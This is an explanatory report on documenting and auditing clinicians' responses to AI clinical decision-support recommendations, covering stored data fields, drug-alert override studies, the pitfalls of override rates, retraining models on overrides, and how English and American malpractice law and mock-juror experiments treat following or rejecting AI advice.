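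An honest late entry is much easier to explain than a chart altered after a bad outcome. *Late Electronic Medical Record Entries Create Indefensible ED Malpractice Claims* (2018) describes two cases. A physician assistant altered a chart three days after a patient's bad outcome, and the case quickly became indefensible. An emergency physician finished her note on a long resuscitation well into the next day because she had gone with the patient to surgery. Her detailed timeline helped her defense, though the patient's lawyer accused her of inventing it.

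After a patient is harmed, a clinician may still need to add facts to the record that the treating team lacks, such as a drug she gave and forgot to chart. She should mark the entry as late and state that she wrote it after the patient deteriorated. Her recollection of why she rejected the AI's advice can go to the hospital's incident review, where any distortion from hindsight does less damage. Once she hears that a claim has been filed or may be coming, she should add nothing to the record and call her insurer or the hospital's lawyers.

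## Storing the reasons in the electronic record and auditing them

A clinical note explains one decision to the next clinician. To find out whether a tool is failing, or whether clinicians are responding to it badly, a hospital has to compare hundreds of decisions, so it needs the same facts about each one in a form it can count.

### What to store for each recommendation

The table lists the data a system should keep, with entries for the woman in the invented sepsis case. Software can fill in most of the fields without effort from the clinician.

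| Field | Entry for the sepsis flag | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Heart rate 112, raised lactate and white cells, with the time of each | Find wrong or outdated data |
| Output as displayed | "Sepsis Risk High" and the list of contributing factors | Reconstruct what the clinician saw |
| Tool version | Model version and alert threshold | Separate a software change from a change in clinicians' behavior |
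| Times | Displayed 2:10, opened 2:22, lactate ordered 2:41 | Establish the order of events |
| User | Resident, medical ward | Ask the right person |
| First assessment | None entered before the flag | Judge whether any agreement was independent |
| Response | Deferred, then rejected | Count responses |
| Reason | No source of infection on exam; albuterol could explain the lactate | Judge whether the decision had adequate grounds |
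| Action taken | Cultures and repeat lactate; no antibiotics | See what replaced the advice |
| Later outcome | Repeat lactate lower; culture results when ready | Find out who was right |

Singh and colleagues propose a record with seven fields: the patient's state, the recommendation, the response, the action, the clinician, the organization's circumstances and the later outcome. There is no separate field for the reason. They would infer it from the alternative the clinician chose, her past overrides, her colleagues' responses and any reason she selected from a menu. Inference may be good enough for adjusting software, but a colleague who needs to know why a resident withheld antibiotics should have the resident's own explanation.

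Singh and colleagues want the software to link each rejected recommendation to what the clinician did next for the same patient. A physician may override a drug interaction warning but later stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram because of it (*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, 2022). Without the link, the log would show only an override, even though the warning worked.

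Each input needs a label showing its source, because software may fill in a missing value. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a program that matches patients to clinical trials. It marks each fact as observed in the record, filled in under a stated policy, or unresolved. It also lists the smallest changes that would reverse its decision. If sepsis software assumed a normal temperature, this kind of label would show that nobody had taken one. VERDICT uses a language model to translate the chart into this form. The model can make mistakes, but a reader can trace each fact back to the source text.

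### Records that a reviewer can re-run

A chatbot's explanation may omit the finding that determined its answer, so a saved transcript is a weak basis for an audit. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative called Decision2Care, which assigns a probability to every option when working up emergency patients. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions, such as ordering a test when its probability reaches 0.5. The program logs each question, the patient data it used, the probabilities and the rule it applied.

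In one case, a patient had abdominal pain after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the program still gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 0.89 and a clot in the lung 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT and to 0.96 after a chest CT. A reviewer can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

The program takes about two seconds to work up a case, so a reviewer can remove a result and run the case again. When the researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme tests, accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. The program was confident but wrong in four cases, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report.

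Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past admissions correctly, but Bao and colleagues have yet to test it prospectively. It answered an average of 233 questions per case, far more than a clinician could review. A practical system would have the clinician respond to the diagnosis and proposed orders, and store the other answers for auditors.

Auditors should judge each step on what was known at the time. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) does this for AI systems and rates potential harm separately from clinical validity, because a correct final diagnosis can hide a dangerous step. It also checks whether corrective feedback fixes an error without creating a new one. Hospitals could apply the same check to overrides, because a resident who correctly rejects a recommendation for antibiotics still creates a risk if she doesn't arrange a recheck.

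### Whether recorded reasons are true

Most of the evidence on override reasons comes from drug alerts, which warn prescribers about interactions, allergies or doses. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies assessed clinical outcomes, so there is much less evidence on whether overrides harm patients than on how often they happen. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broader review, found that whether an override was appropriate depended largely on the type of alert.

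Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked prescribers' recorded reasons for overriding alerts against patients' charts. The alerts came from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and prescribers had to choose a reason before they could override one. The researchers judged 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, then looked for evidence that the prescribers had done what they said.

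| Reason chosen | Appropriate overrides | Chart supported the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60.0%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |

The researchers used a lenient test for the figure in the last row, requiring only that enough time had passed since the patient started the newer drug. But they chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so other prescribers may have done better.

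A prescriber who chooses "will monitor" may mean to do it and then forget. A better menu would ask her for the test and the date as soon as she chose that reason, and create an order from her answer. The resident's "repeat lactate at 5:40" would then appear on the ward's task list even if she forgot it.

### How excess alerts produce meaningless entries

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. The software prompted them for a reason each time, but they chose "no overridden reason selected" in 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" in another 43.4%, so about four in five overrides had no informative reason. Physicians typed a comment in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of these comments were nonsense,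 such as "S," "CCCC" or "Gjgfh."

The volume of alerts helps explain the nonsense entries. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered, and almost 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug. Ordering a 9 mg dose of warfarin as tablets of different strengths could set off several. Physicians were prompted for a reason each time, and so learned that any entry would be accepted.

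Two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. They reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, so that percentage can't be applied to all 4.2 million overrides. They judged 32 of the 37 overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, but only 16 of the 37 overrides of alerts about newly recorded allergies. Physicians may have formed a habit of overriding harmless alerts and carried it over to dangerous ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic.

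Badly timed alerts have a similar effect. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about resuscitation status, which was not the priority at the time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found an alert that appeared when physicians opened the medication review before pharmacists had finished their part. Physicians were sensible to dismiss it, and requiring them to give a reason would have recorded the hospital's scheduling problem as a clinical decision.

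### Free text, menus and mixed forms

Free text is best for discovering problems that nobody anticipated. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) reports that the comments clinicians typed when they overrode alerts exposed malfunctions in 26% of all the active rules in the system. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* quotes several. "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" gives a potassium result that contradicts the warning, and "He is on beta blocker!" suggests that the software had missed a drug the patient was taking. "You are stupid" is less specific but still a reason to inspect the alert. The researchers found that searching for irritable words could help even hospitals with few resources find faulty alerts.

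Free-text comments take time to write and are hard to count. Menus solve both problems, but only if the options state meaningful reasons. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collected common choices from 23 studies, including "physician aware," which adds nothing beyond the fact that the physician responded. A prescriber may also have had a reason that the entry doesn't record. In the study by Slight and colleagues, prescribers chose "other" without explanation 80 times, and the chart contained a possible reason in 70 of those cases.

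A short menu with an optional comment is usually the best compromise. The alert that Samal and colleagues studied worked this way. Physicians left 98 comments, some of which gave useful facts that the menu had no option for, such as that another doctor was managing the problem or that the patient could not tolerate the drug.

For an AI tool, the menu could use the seven kinds of reason for deviations given earlier. It also needs "agree, but not now" and "agree, but I need help to do this." No option should be preselected, and each choice should prompt a follow-up action. For example, "wrong data" could open the medication list for correction, and "untested patient group" could notify the team that maintains the tool.

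### Making agreement and disagreement equally easy

The alerts in the studies by Slight, Alsaidan and Samal and their colleagues all prompted prescribers for a reason when they overrode an alert, but not when they accepted it. Overriding therefore takes more effort, which favors accepting the software's recommendation, especially when the orders are already selected, as in the blood pressure alert.

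It is less clear how much requiring a reason changes decisions. The earlier antibiotic trial found that a mandatory justification reduced prescribing. But *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed several redesigns of drug alerts, including a required reason for overriding, and only one appeared to increase acceptance: tailoring alerts to the separate roles of pharmacists and prescribers. Prescribers who see an alert many times a day may learn the quickest way to dismiss it.

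Entering a reason can also become a way to get a questionable prescription past review. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study, examined software that flags such prescriptions. The hospital intercepted 40.87% of flagged prescriptions that had no documented reason for keeping the original, but only 3.06% of those that had one. Physicians who gave a reason had probably already made up their minds, so the reason may not have caused the difference. Still, 25,844 flagged prescriptions had a documented reason, and a hospital cannot know how many of those reasons were sound if it never reads a sample of them.

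A fairer screen would require as many clicks to accept a recommendation as to reject it. A clinician who accepts could choose between "already my plan," "changed my plan" and "following protocol," and one who rejects could choose from the menu of reasons. Choosing an acceptance option would take a second and would record whether the clinician had already reached the same decision or adopted the AI's advice. Pre-selected orders are reasonable for a harmless blood test or when a delay would be dangerous. For a drug with serious side effects, the clinician should have to select the drug and dose herself.

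Even a fair screen should appear only when the reason is worth recording. Singh and colleagues consider ten seconds of data entry per recommendation intolerable in a clinic that handles dozens an hour. At 36 recommendations an hour, data entry would take six minutes. The software can apply parts of the earlier test for when to write a reason, for instance by asking only when the order is high-risk or the patient is outside the group on which the tool was tested.

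### An audit of accepted and rejected advice

The ear-disease study described earlier shows why an audit has to include accepted recommendations. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images without AI and again three months later with it. The table covers the 499 readings in which the clinician's diagnosis without AI differed from the AI's.

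| Final diagnosis | Accepted the AI's answer | Rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 379 | 33 | 412 |
| Wrong | 16 | 71 | 87 |
| Total | 395 | 104 | 499 |

An audit confined to rejections would cover 104 readings, including 71 errors. It would show that these clinicians often rejected good advice. But it would exclude the 16 readings in which a clinician adopted a wrong answer. These make up 18% of the errors in the table and are the ones most likely to involve automation bias. The audit would also exclude the 379 correct acceptances, so it could not show whether the tool did more good than harm.

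Wrong acceptances are hard to find because they are rare. An auditor who picked 50 of the 395 acceptances at random would expect to find two errors and would have about a one-in-nine chance of finding none. The auditor would sample more efficiently by picking more cases where a mistake would be serious, or where the patient later returned or deteriorated.

The researchers could identify the 499 disagreements only because they had the clinicians' earlier diagnoses. A hospital log that stored only the AI's answer and the final diagnosis would mix the 395 acceptances with readings in which the clinician had agreed from the start. The first-assessment field in the table of stored data makes it possible to separate them. A hospital does not need this field for every patient, but it could ask clinicians to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer in a random sample of cases.

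The study also included an image only if two specialists agreed on the diagnosis, so every image had a settled answer. Hospitals see the ambiguous cases this rule excluded. Their auditors would need later test results or expert reviewers to establish the right answer, and the reviewers should not know which answer came from the AI.

### Why a falling override rate can mislead

Hospitals often treat a lower override rate as a sign that a tool is improving. If the clinicians in the ear study had accepted every AI answer, their override rate would have fallen from 20.8% to zero. They would have lost all 33 correct rejections but fixed most of the 71 wrong rejections, so accuracy would have risen. With a less accurate tool, accepting every answer could have made care worse.

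In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 100 recommendations a month, and 20 are wrong. In January, clinicians reject 18 of the wrong ones and 12 of the right ones. The override rate is 30%, and they make 14 mistakes: the 2 wrong recommendations they followed and the 12 right ones they rejected. By June, they have stopped reading closely and reject only 5 wrong and 5 right recommendations. The override rate drops to 10%, but they now make 20 mistakes, 15 of them from following wrong recommendations.

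An override rate sometimes measures a formula's output rather than clinicians' decisions. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports reducing an override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. The "overrides" came from a formula that combined the model's stated confidence, the length of its answer and its similarity to the recorded diagnosis. Any score below a threshold counted as an override, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds as they went. The lower rate shows that they changed how often the formula rejected a diagnosis, but it does not measure any clinician's trust.

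A high override rate is also ambiguous. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified decision. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported inappropriate overrides. They recommend measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This takes more work than counting clicks, because someone has to decide which responses were appropriate, but it would have detected the decline between January and June.

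### Who may see override data

Different people need different parts of the record. Clinicians treating the patient need the reason. The team that maintains the tool needs the inputs, outputs and reasons, but seldom the clinician's name. A small group of clinical reviewers may need the name to ask what happened, and managers can usually work with department totals. These divisions are a suggestion, and local law may require others. The proposed Right to Override Act, for example, would restrict the sharing of data that identifies a clinician.

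Ranking clinicians by their override rates would be unfair even if every override were on record. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode it 4% of the time, while those in family and internal medicine overrode it 52% of the time. Differences between their patients probably explain much of the gap, because a family physician renewing a familiar drug is making a different decision from an emergency physician starting a new one. Clinicians overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%) for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 37 of the other 949 (4%).

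If managers punish high rejection rates, clinicians can lower theirs by accepting more advice, including bad advice. They can also choose whichever reason looks best. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that would show supervisors where each clinician lacks skills, so that they can offer help. The nurse practitioner in their heart failure example might honestly choose "not comfortable starting this" if the result is a dosing checklist, but if he expects a poor appraisal, he will choose "not appropriate," giving both the supervisor and the software false information.

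Hospitals still have to act when a clinician is unsafe. In the study by Slight and colleagues, more than half of the prescribers had inappropriately overridden at least three of the eight alerts sampled for each prescriber. A pattern like this justifies a review of the patients' charts by someone with the relevant clinical expertise. Hospitals should base any discipline on what that review finds about the care, because a high override rate may reflect a careless prescriber, unusual patients or a badly designed alert.

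### Retraining a model on clinicians' responses

Developers may want to improve a model by treating each override as evidence that the clinician's choice was better than the software's. In the ear-disease study, however, 71 of the 104 diagnoses that clinicians gave when they rejected the software's advice were wrong, so retraining the model on them would have added more wrong labels than correct ones. Using only the professors' rejections would not have solved the problem, because 15 of their 26 diagnoses were also wrong. A mistaken label in the training data can affect every later patient, whereas a clinician's mistaken diagnosis in a chatbot prompt, as in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, affects one answer.

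Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. Their formula gives a clinician a weight of β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is her estimated skill from 0 to 1, β₀ is the weight everyone receives, and β₁ sets how much skill adds. In a simplified example, 35 clinicians with a skill of 0.2 reject a good but difficult treatment, and 15 with a skill of 0.9 accept it.

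- Equal weights: 35 against the treatment, 15 for it.
- β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1: 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 against, 15 × 1.0 = 15 for.
- β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 1: 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 against, 15 × 1.4 = 21 for.

The second setting keeps the good recommendation, but the third would still remove it. So the correction depends on numbers the developers choose as well as on the estimates of skill.

Those estimates are partly circular. The system rates a clinician as skilled in an area when the current model predicts her choices well, so a clinician who is right where the model is wrong may be rated as unskilled. Singh and colleagues respond by testing the retrained model against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the actions it recommends are associated with worse results. This safeguard is sensible but hard to carry out. Patients whose clinicians override the advice may have already been sicker, and some go elsewhere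 for care, so the hospital never learns what happened to them.

Weighting clinicians' choices by skill can also amplify a mistake that experts share, and the choices may reflect bias against some groups of patients. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking adds hundreds of apparent endorsements, and training on them pushes the model toward what it already recommends. The recorded reasons are also unreliable training data, since "will monitor" was true in only about a third of the overrides that Slight and colleagues checked.

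Some systems learn to hide alerts that a particular prescriber usually dismisses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists this as a proposed remedy for alert fatigue and notes that single-site studies have found it feasible. Hiding these alerts could spare a careful prescriber many useless interruptions, but a careless prescriber who dismisses everything would get the fewest warnings.

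Once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so the record stops collecting the responses that could show that dropping it was a mistake. Override rates may even improve. Singh and colleagues recommend tracking what the system no longer recommends, comparing it with guidelines, and occasionally showing clinicians recommendations that the model now ranks low. A hospital can do the first two with the stored record if it has kept the old model's outputs and version numbers for longer than the legal minimum for logs.

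## How the record is judged after a patient is harmed

Unlike an auditor, who reviews hundreds of decisions, a court judges one, already knowing that it ended badly. Suppose the resident in the invented sepsis case was wrong. The woman had early pneumonia, her second lactate came back higher, and her kidneys failed before the antibiotics took effect. The patient's lawyers have the audit log, which shows a flag at 2:10 p.m., and the resident's note on why she waited. The flag was correct, but that alone does not make the resident negligent. The court has to decide whether waiting was reasonable given what she knew, or should have known, that afternoon.

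### Negligence in English law

A patient who sues in England must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the care fell below the required standard (breach), and that this failure caused her harm (causation). AI makes little difference to the duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care with or without AI. Most disputes will be about breach and causation.

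Judges decide breach by the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests described earlier, which require a doctor to have the support of responsible, logically defensible medical opinion. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. He lost his case because responsible doctors at the time differed over these precautions. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube. The defendant won again, but the judges said that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. Berz notes that courts have since used this power to scrutinize doctors who did not use an available diagnostic technology.

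In the resident's case, experts would testify about whether responsible physicians would have sent cultures and waited three hours. If her supporting experts relied on the normal temperature and overlooked that steroids can mask a fever, the judge could reject their opinion as illogical. Her note would help because it mentions the steroids.

The most detailed guidance on how these rules apply to AI is a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law in technology. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, was drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce expects courts to hear expert evidence on what a reasonable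 professional would have done in the same task and situation. A clinician who does not understand a tool well enough will find it harder to show that she used reasonable care. Legal Futures reports that the Taskforce thinks a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs will probably be found negligent.

### Following wrong advice

Berz imagines a clinician who stops investigating a patient because an AI tool has not flagged a brain tumor. The patient does have a tumor, and the harm is irreversible by the time anyone finds it. If a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, has recommended the tool, Berz would start by presuming that relying on it was reasonable.

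Several facts could weaken that defense. The clinician may have used the tool outside its intended scope, or on a group of patients for whom nobody had validated it. The patient's history or blood tests may have contradicted its recommendation. A heat map may have highlighted a part of the scan that did not fit the AI's diagnosis, in which case the clinician should have checked with conventional tests. Even without these warning signs, Berz thinks the clinician may need to investigate further when a mistake could kill the patient and the tool gives no discernible reason for its answer. Relying on the output is generally reasonable if an examination or another test independently supports it, even if nobody can explain how the model works.

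This makes two parts of an acceptance entry especially useful in court: the independent findings, and the limits that the clinician checked.

A defendant may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. Courts require only that the general kind of harm, such as a misdiagnosis, was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Berz suggests that a patient could answer this defense with data showing that the tool had repeatedly failed in the same way. A hospital's own audit could supply such data, and if the hospital had seen the pattern and done nothing, the audit would count against it.

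### Rejecting correct advice

Under Berz's approach, a clinician who rejects correct advice should be liable only if using the tool was lawful and appropriate for the patient, an authoritative body had endorsed the tool, and the clinician could understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. Even then, rejecting the advice is not automatically negligent, but the clinician should explain the clinical reasons for doing so. If a tool later becomes part of ordinary practice, clinicians will have to justify rejecting its advice by pointing to facts about the patient, as the resident's note does, or to known weaknesses of the tool.

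A clinician can also face a claim for not using AI. Clyde & Co describes the Taskforce's example of a radiologist whose decision not to use a system that is good at finding tumors does not withstand logical analysis. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, one of England's most senior judges predicts that liability will arise as much from not using AI as from using it.

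Even if the resident breached her duty, the patient must still prove causation by showing that antibiotics that afternoon would probably have saved her kidneys. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why the patient could not, in a suitable case, rely instead on the rule that a breach can be enough to prove causation if it materially contributed to the damage.

Causation can be harder to prove when a clinician didn't use a tool she should have used, because someone must establish what the tool would have recommended. If sepsis software was running in the background, its log shows what it recommended. A chatbot may give a different answer months later, so asking it then would be weak evidence of what it would have told the clinician.

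### American law and the lack of cases

American malpractice law has the same basic elements, but a lay jury usually decides whether the physician's care was reasonable. Each side hires its own medical experts, and the jurors choose between them. A physician who rejected a correct AI recommendation therefore has to persuade the jurors that she had good reason to reject it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this system with Germany's, where the court appoints an independent expert whose opinion often settles the matter. It also reports that the standard in both countries has moved away from customary practice toward what a competent physician would do in the circumstances.

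*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experts' view that there are few established precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. In England, NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. More rulings may be slow to arrive. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most American malpractice cases settle out of court and that those that go to trial take years.

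It is also unclear how many AI claims the NHS has received. NHS Resolution asks its members to report potential AI claims early because such claims are still relatively new. A freedom of information request to NHS Resolution, *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities*, was for the number of claims between 2014 and 2025 in which technology, software or AI was a primary cause. The web page on the request gives no totals. This count could also miss many relevant cases, because the AI is not the primary cause of the harm when a doctor wrongly rejects its good advice.

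### Missing outputs and missing reasons

A patient who never saw the screen may be unable to prove what the software recommended. If the hospital lost or deleted that information, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it resolves the uncertainty against the party responsible for the missing information. Berz argues that English courts could do this when nobody kept the AI's outputs or a record of how clinicians responded to them.

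The argument relies mainly on two cases that did not involve AI. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments, so nobody could say exactly how loud the workplace had been. The court viewed the worker's evidence more favorably and the employer's more skeptically, because the employer's breach had created the gap in the evidence.

This approach has limits. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the judge refused to draw the inference the claimant wanted from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to preserve the log. Whether a court draws an inference also depends on how closely the missing material relates to the alleged breach. Berz derives two questions for AI cases: did a breach of duty cause the gap in the evidence, and was the duty meant to protect against that kind of gap?

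A court may treat a missing log differently from a missing reason. If a hospital had to keep the sepsis software's log and deleted it early, a court might accept a nurse's recollection that the flag appeared at noon, two hours before anyone acted. If the hospital deleted the log after the required period, the patient would have a weaker argument. A missing reason is even harder for the patient to use, because the patient would first have to establish that the clinician had a duty to record it. NHS Resolution's request that organizations document reasons is advice, and doctors' general duty to record findings and decisions does not specifically mention their response to software. Berz thinks *Shawe-Lincoln* may work against a defendant who kept no record of how she weighed the AI's advice, but the judge's refusal in that case helped the defendant.

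Even when a court draws an inference, the patient still has the burden of proof. She may also ask the court to infer negligence from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. Berz expects this to be difficult, because even validated tools make errors and several organizations usually share control of them. EU law may help patients more. Berz argues that the European ruling in *Sanofi Pasteur* supports letting claimants rely on circumstantial evidence when a hospital or developer has not kept the records that the AI Act requires.

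### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

With so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment and analyzed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

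The patient had ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient deteriorated as a result. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

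| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

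Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave. German physicians were more lenient overall, but the AI also influenced their ratings when the dose was nonstandard. Their ratings matter because German courts rely on medical experts. A physician who disagrees with AI may still be at a disadvantage when doctors, rather than jurors, assess the care.

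The differences in ratings were modest. Even the lowest-rated decision scored above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think that a careful physician could have made it. The study also used a single cancer case and collected ratings rather than verdicts.

Radiologists did worse in an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Each of the 1,334 adult participants read one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

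Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes three versions of the brain bleed case, in which the radiologist made the same mistake each time. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong) reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to assume AI gets everything right. For the sepsis device described earlier, a defense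 lawyer could tell the jury how few of its flags were correct in the validation study. Figures from the resident's own hospital would be more persuasive, if the hospital had collected them.

News reports in November 2026 made it look like a new finding that doctors who disagree with AI lose before mock juries. Bettelheim's article for Axios gives figures of 72.9% for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the lung cancer, both from the 2025 study. *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*, by Das, repeats the Axios report. Both articles cover the same experiment, so they add no independent evidence.

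### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same research group tested in 2026 whether a radiologist's way of working affects how people judge a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

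In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of the 142 participants given this version, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. In the other version, the radiologist read the scan first without AI and then again with it. Only 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) decided that this radiologist had failed in the duty of care, although the radiologist had missed the bleed twice.

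The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's result, so it cannot show which mattered. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI has missed the abnormality too. More than half of the participants still sided with the patient. Reading every scan twice also takes time that many departments do not have.

The researchers also told participants as a fact that the first reading had happened. In a real trial, the radiologist would have to prove it. A timestamped first impression, saved before the AI's result appeared, would be good evidence, and much better than the radiologist's memory of a scan from two years earlier.

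### Blame directed at hospitals

Patients can also blame the hospital. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), from a team led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, describes two experiments, mostly with British participants. In the first, about 300 people judged a harmful event. They held the hospital most responsible when an AI system had acted alone, less responsible when the AI and a physician had worked together, and least responsible when a physician had acted alone.

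The second experiment, with about 600 people, compared three forms of collaboration, which the researchers called autonomous, sequential and interactive. The table shows how much participants held the hospital responsible, and how likely they thought they were to complain or take legal action. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood.

| Who provided the care | Responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
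|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration significantly reduced blame and complaints compared with AI alone; having a physician somewhere in the process was not enough. The reduction in legal action was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), so the study is weaker evidence that a hospital would face fewer lawsuits. The Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, concludes that hospitals should keep physicians' oversight visible and meaningful.

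### Whether a written reason protects the clinician

None of these experiments varied what the clinician wrote. Participants learned how many times the radiologist had read the scan, but no experiment compared a report explaining why the flagged area was not a bleed with one that gave no explanation. The idea that a written reason protects a clinician in court is therefore an inference from other evidence.

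It is reasonable to infer that recording the reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation helps a clinician defend the decision. English law calls for an explanation when a clinician departs from accepted guidance, and an explanation written at the time is more credible than one produced after a claim arrives. Mock jurors were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had formed an independent view, and a note can help prove that a clinician did so.

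A note can also hurt the clinician. It proves that she saw the warning, and it gives the patient's expert specific reasoning to criticize. If the resident had written "no fever, so not infected," the expert would point out that the patient's steroids can suppress a fever. However, leaving out the reason would seldom hide that she had seen the warning, because the audit log would show when she opened it. She would then have to explain her response to the warning with no record that she had considered it.

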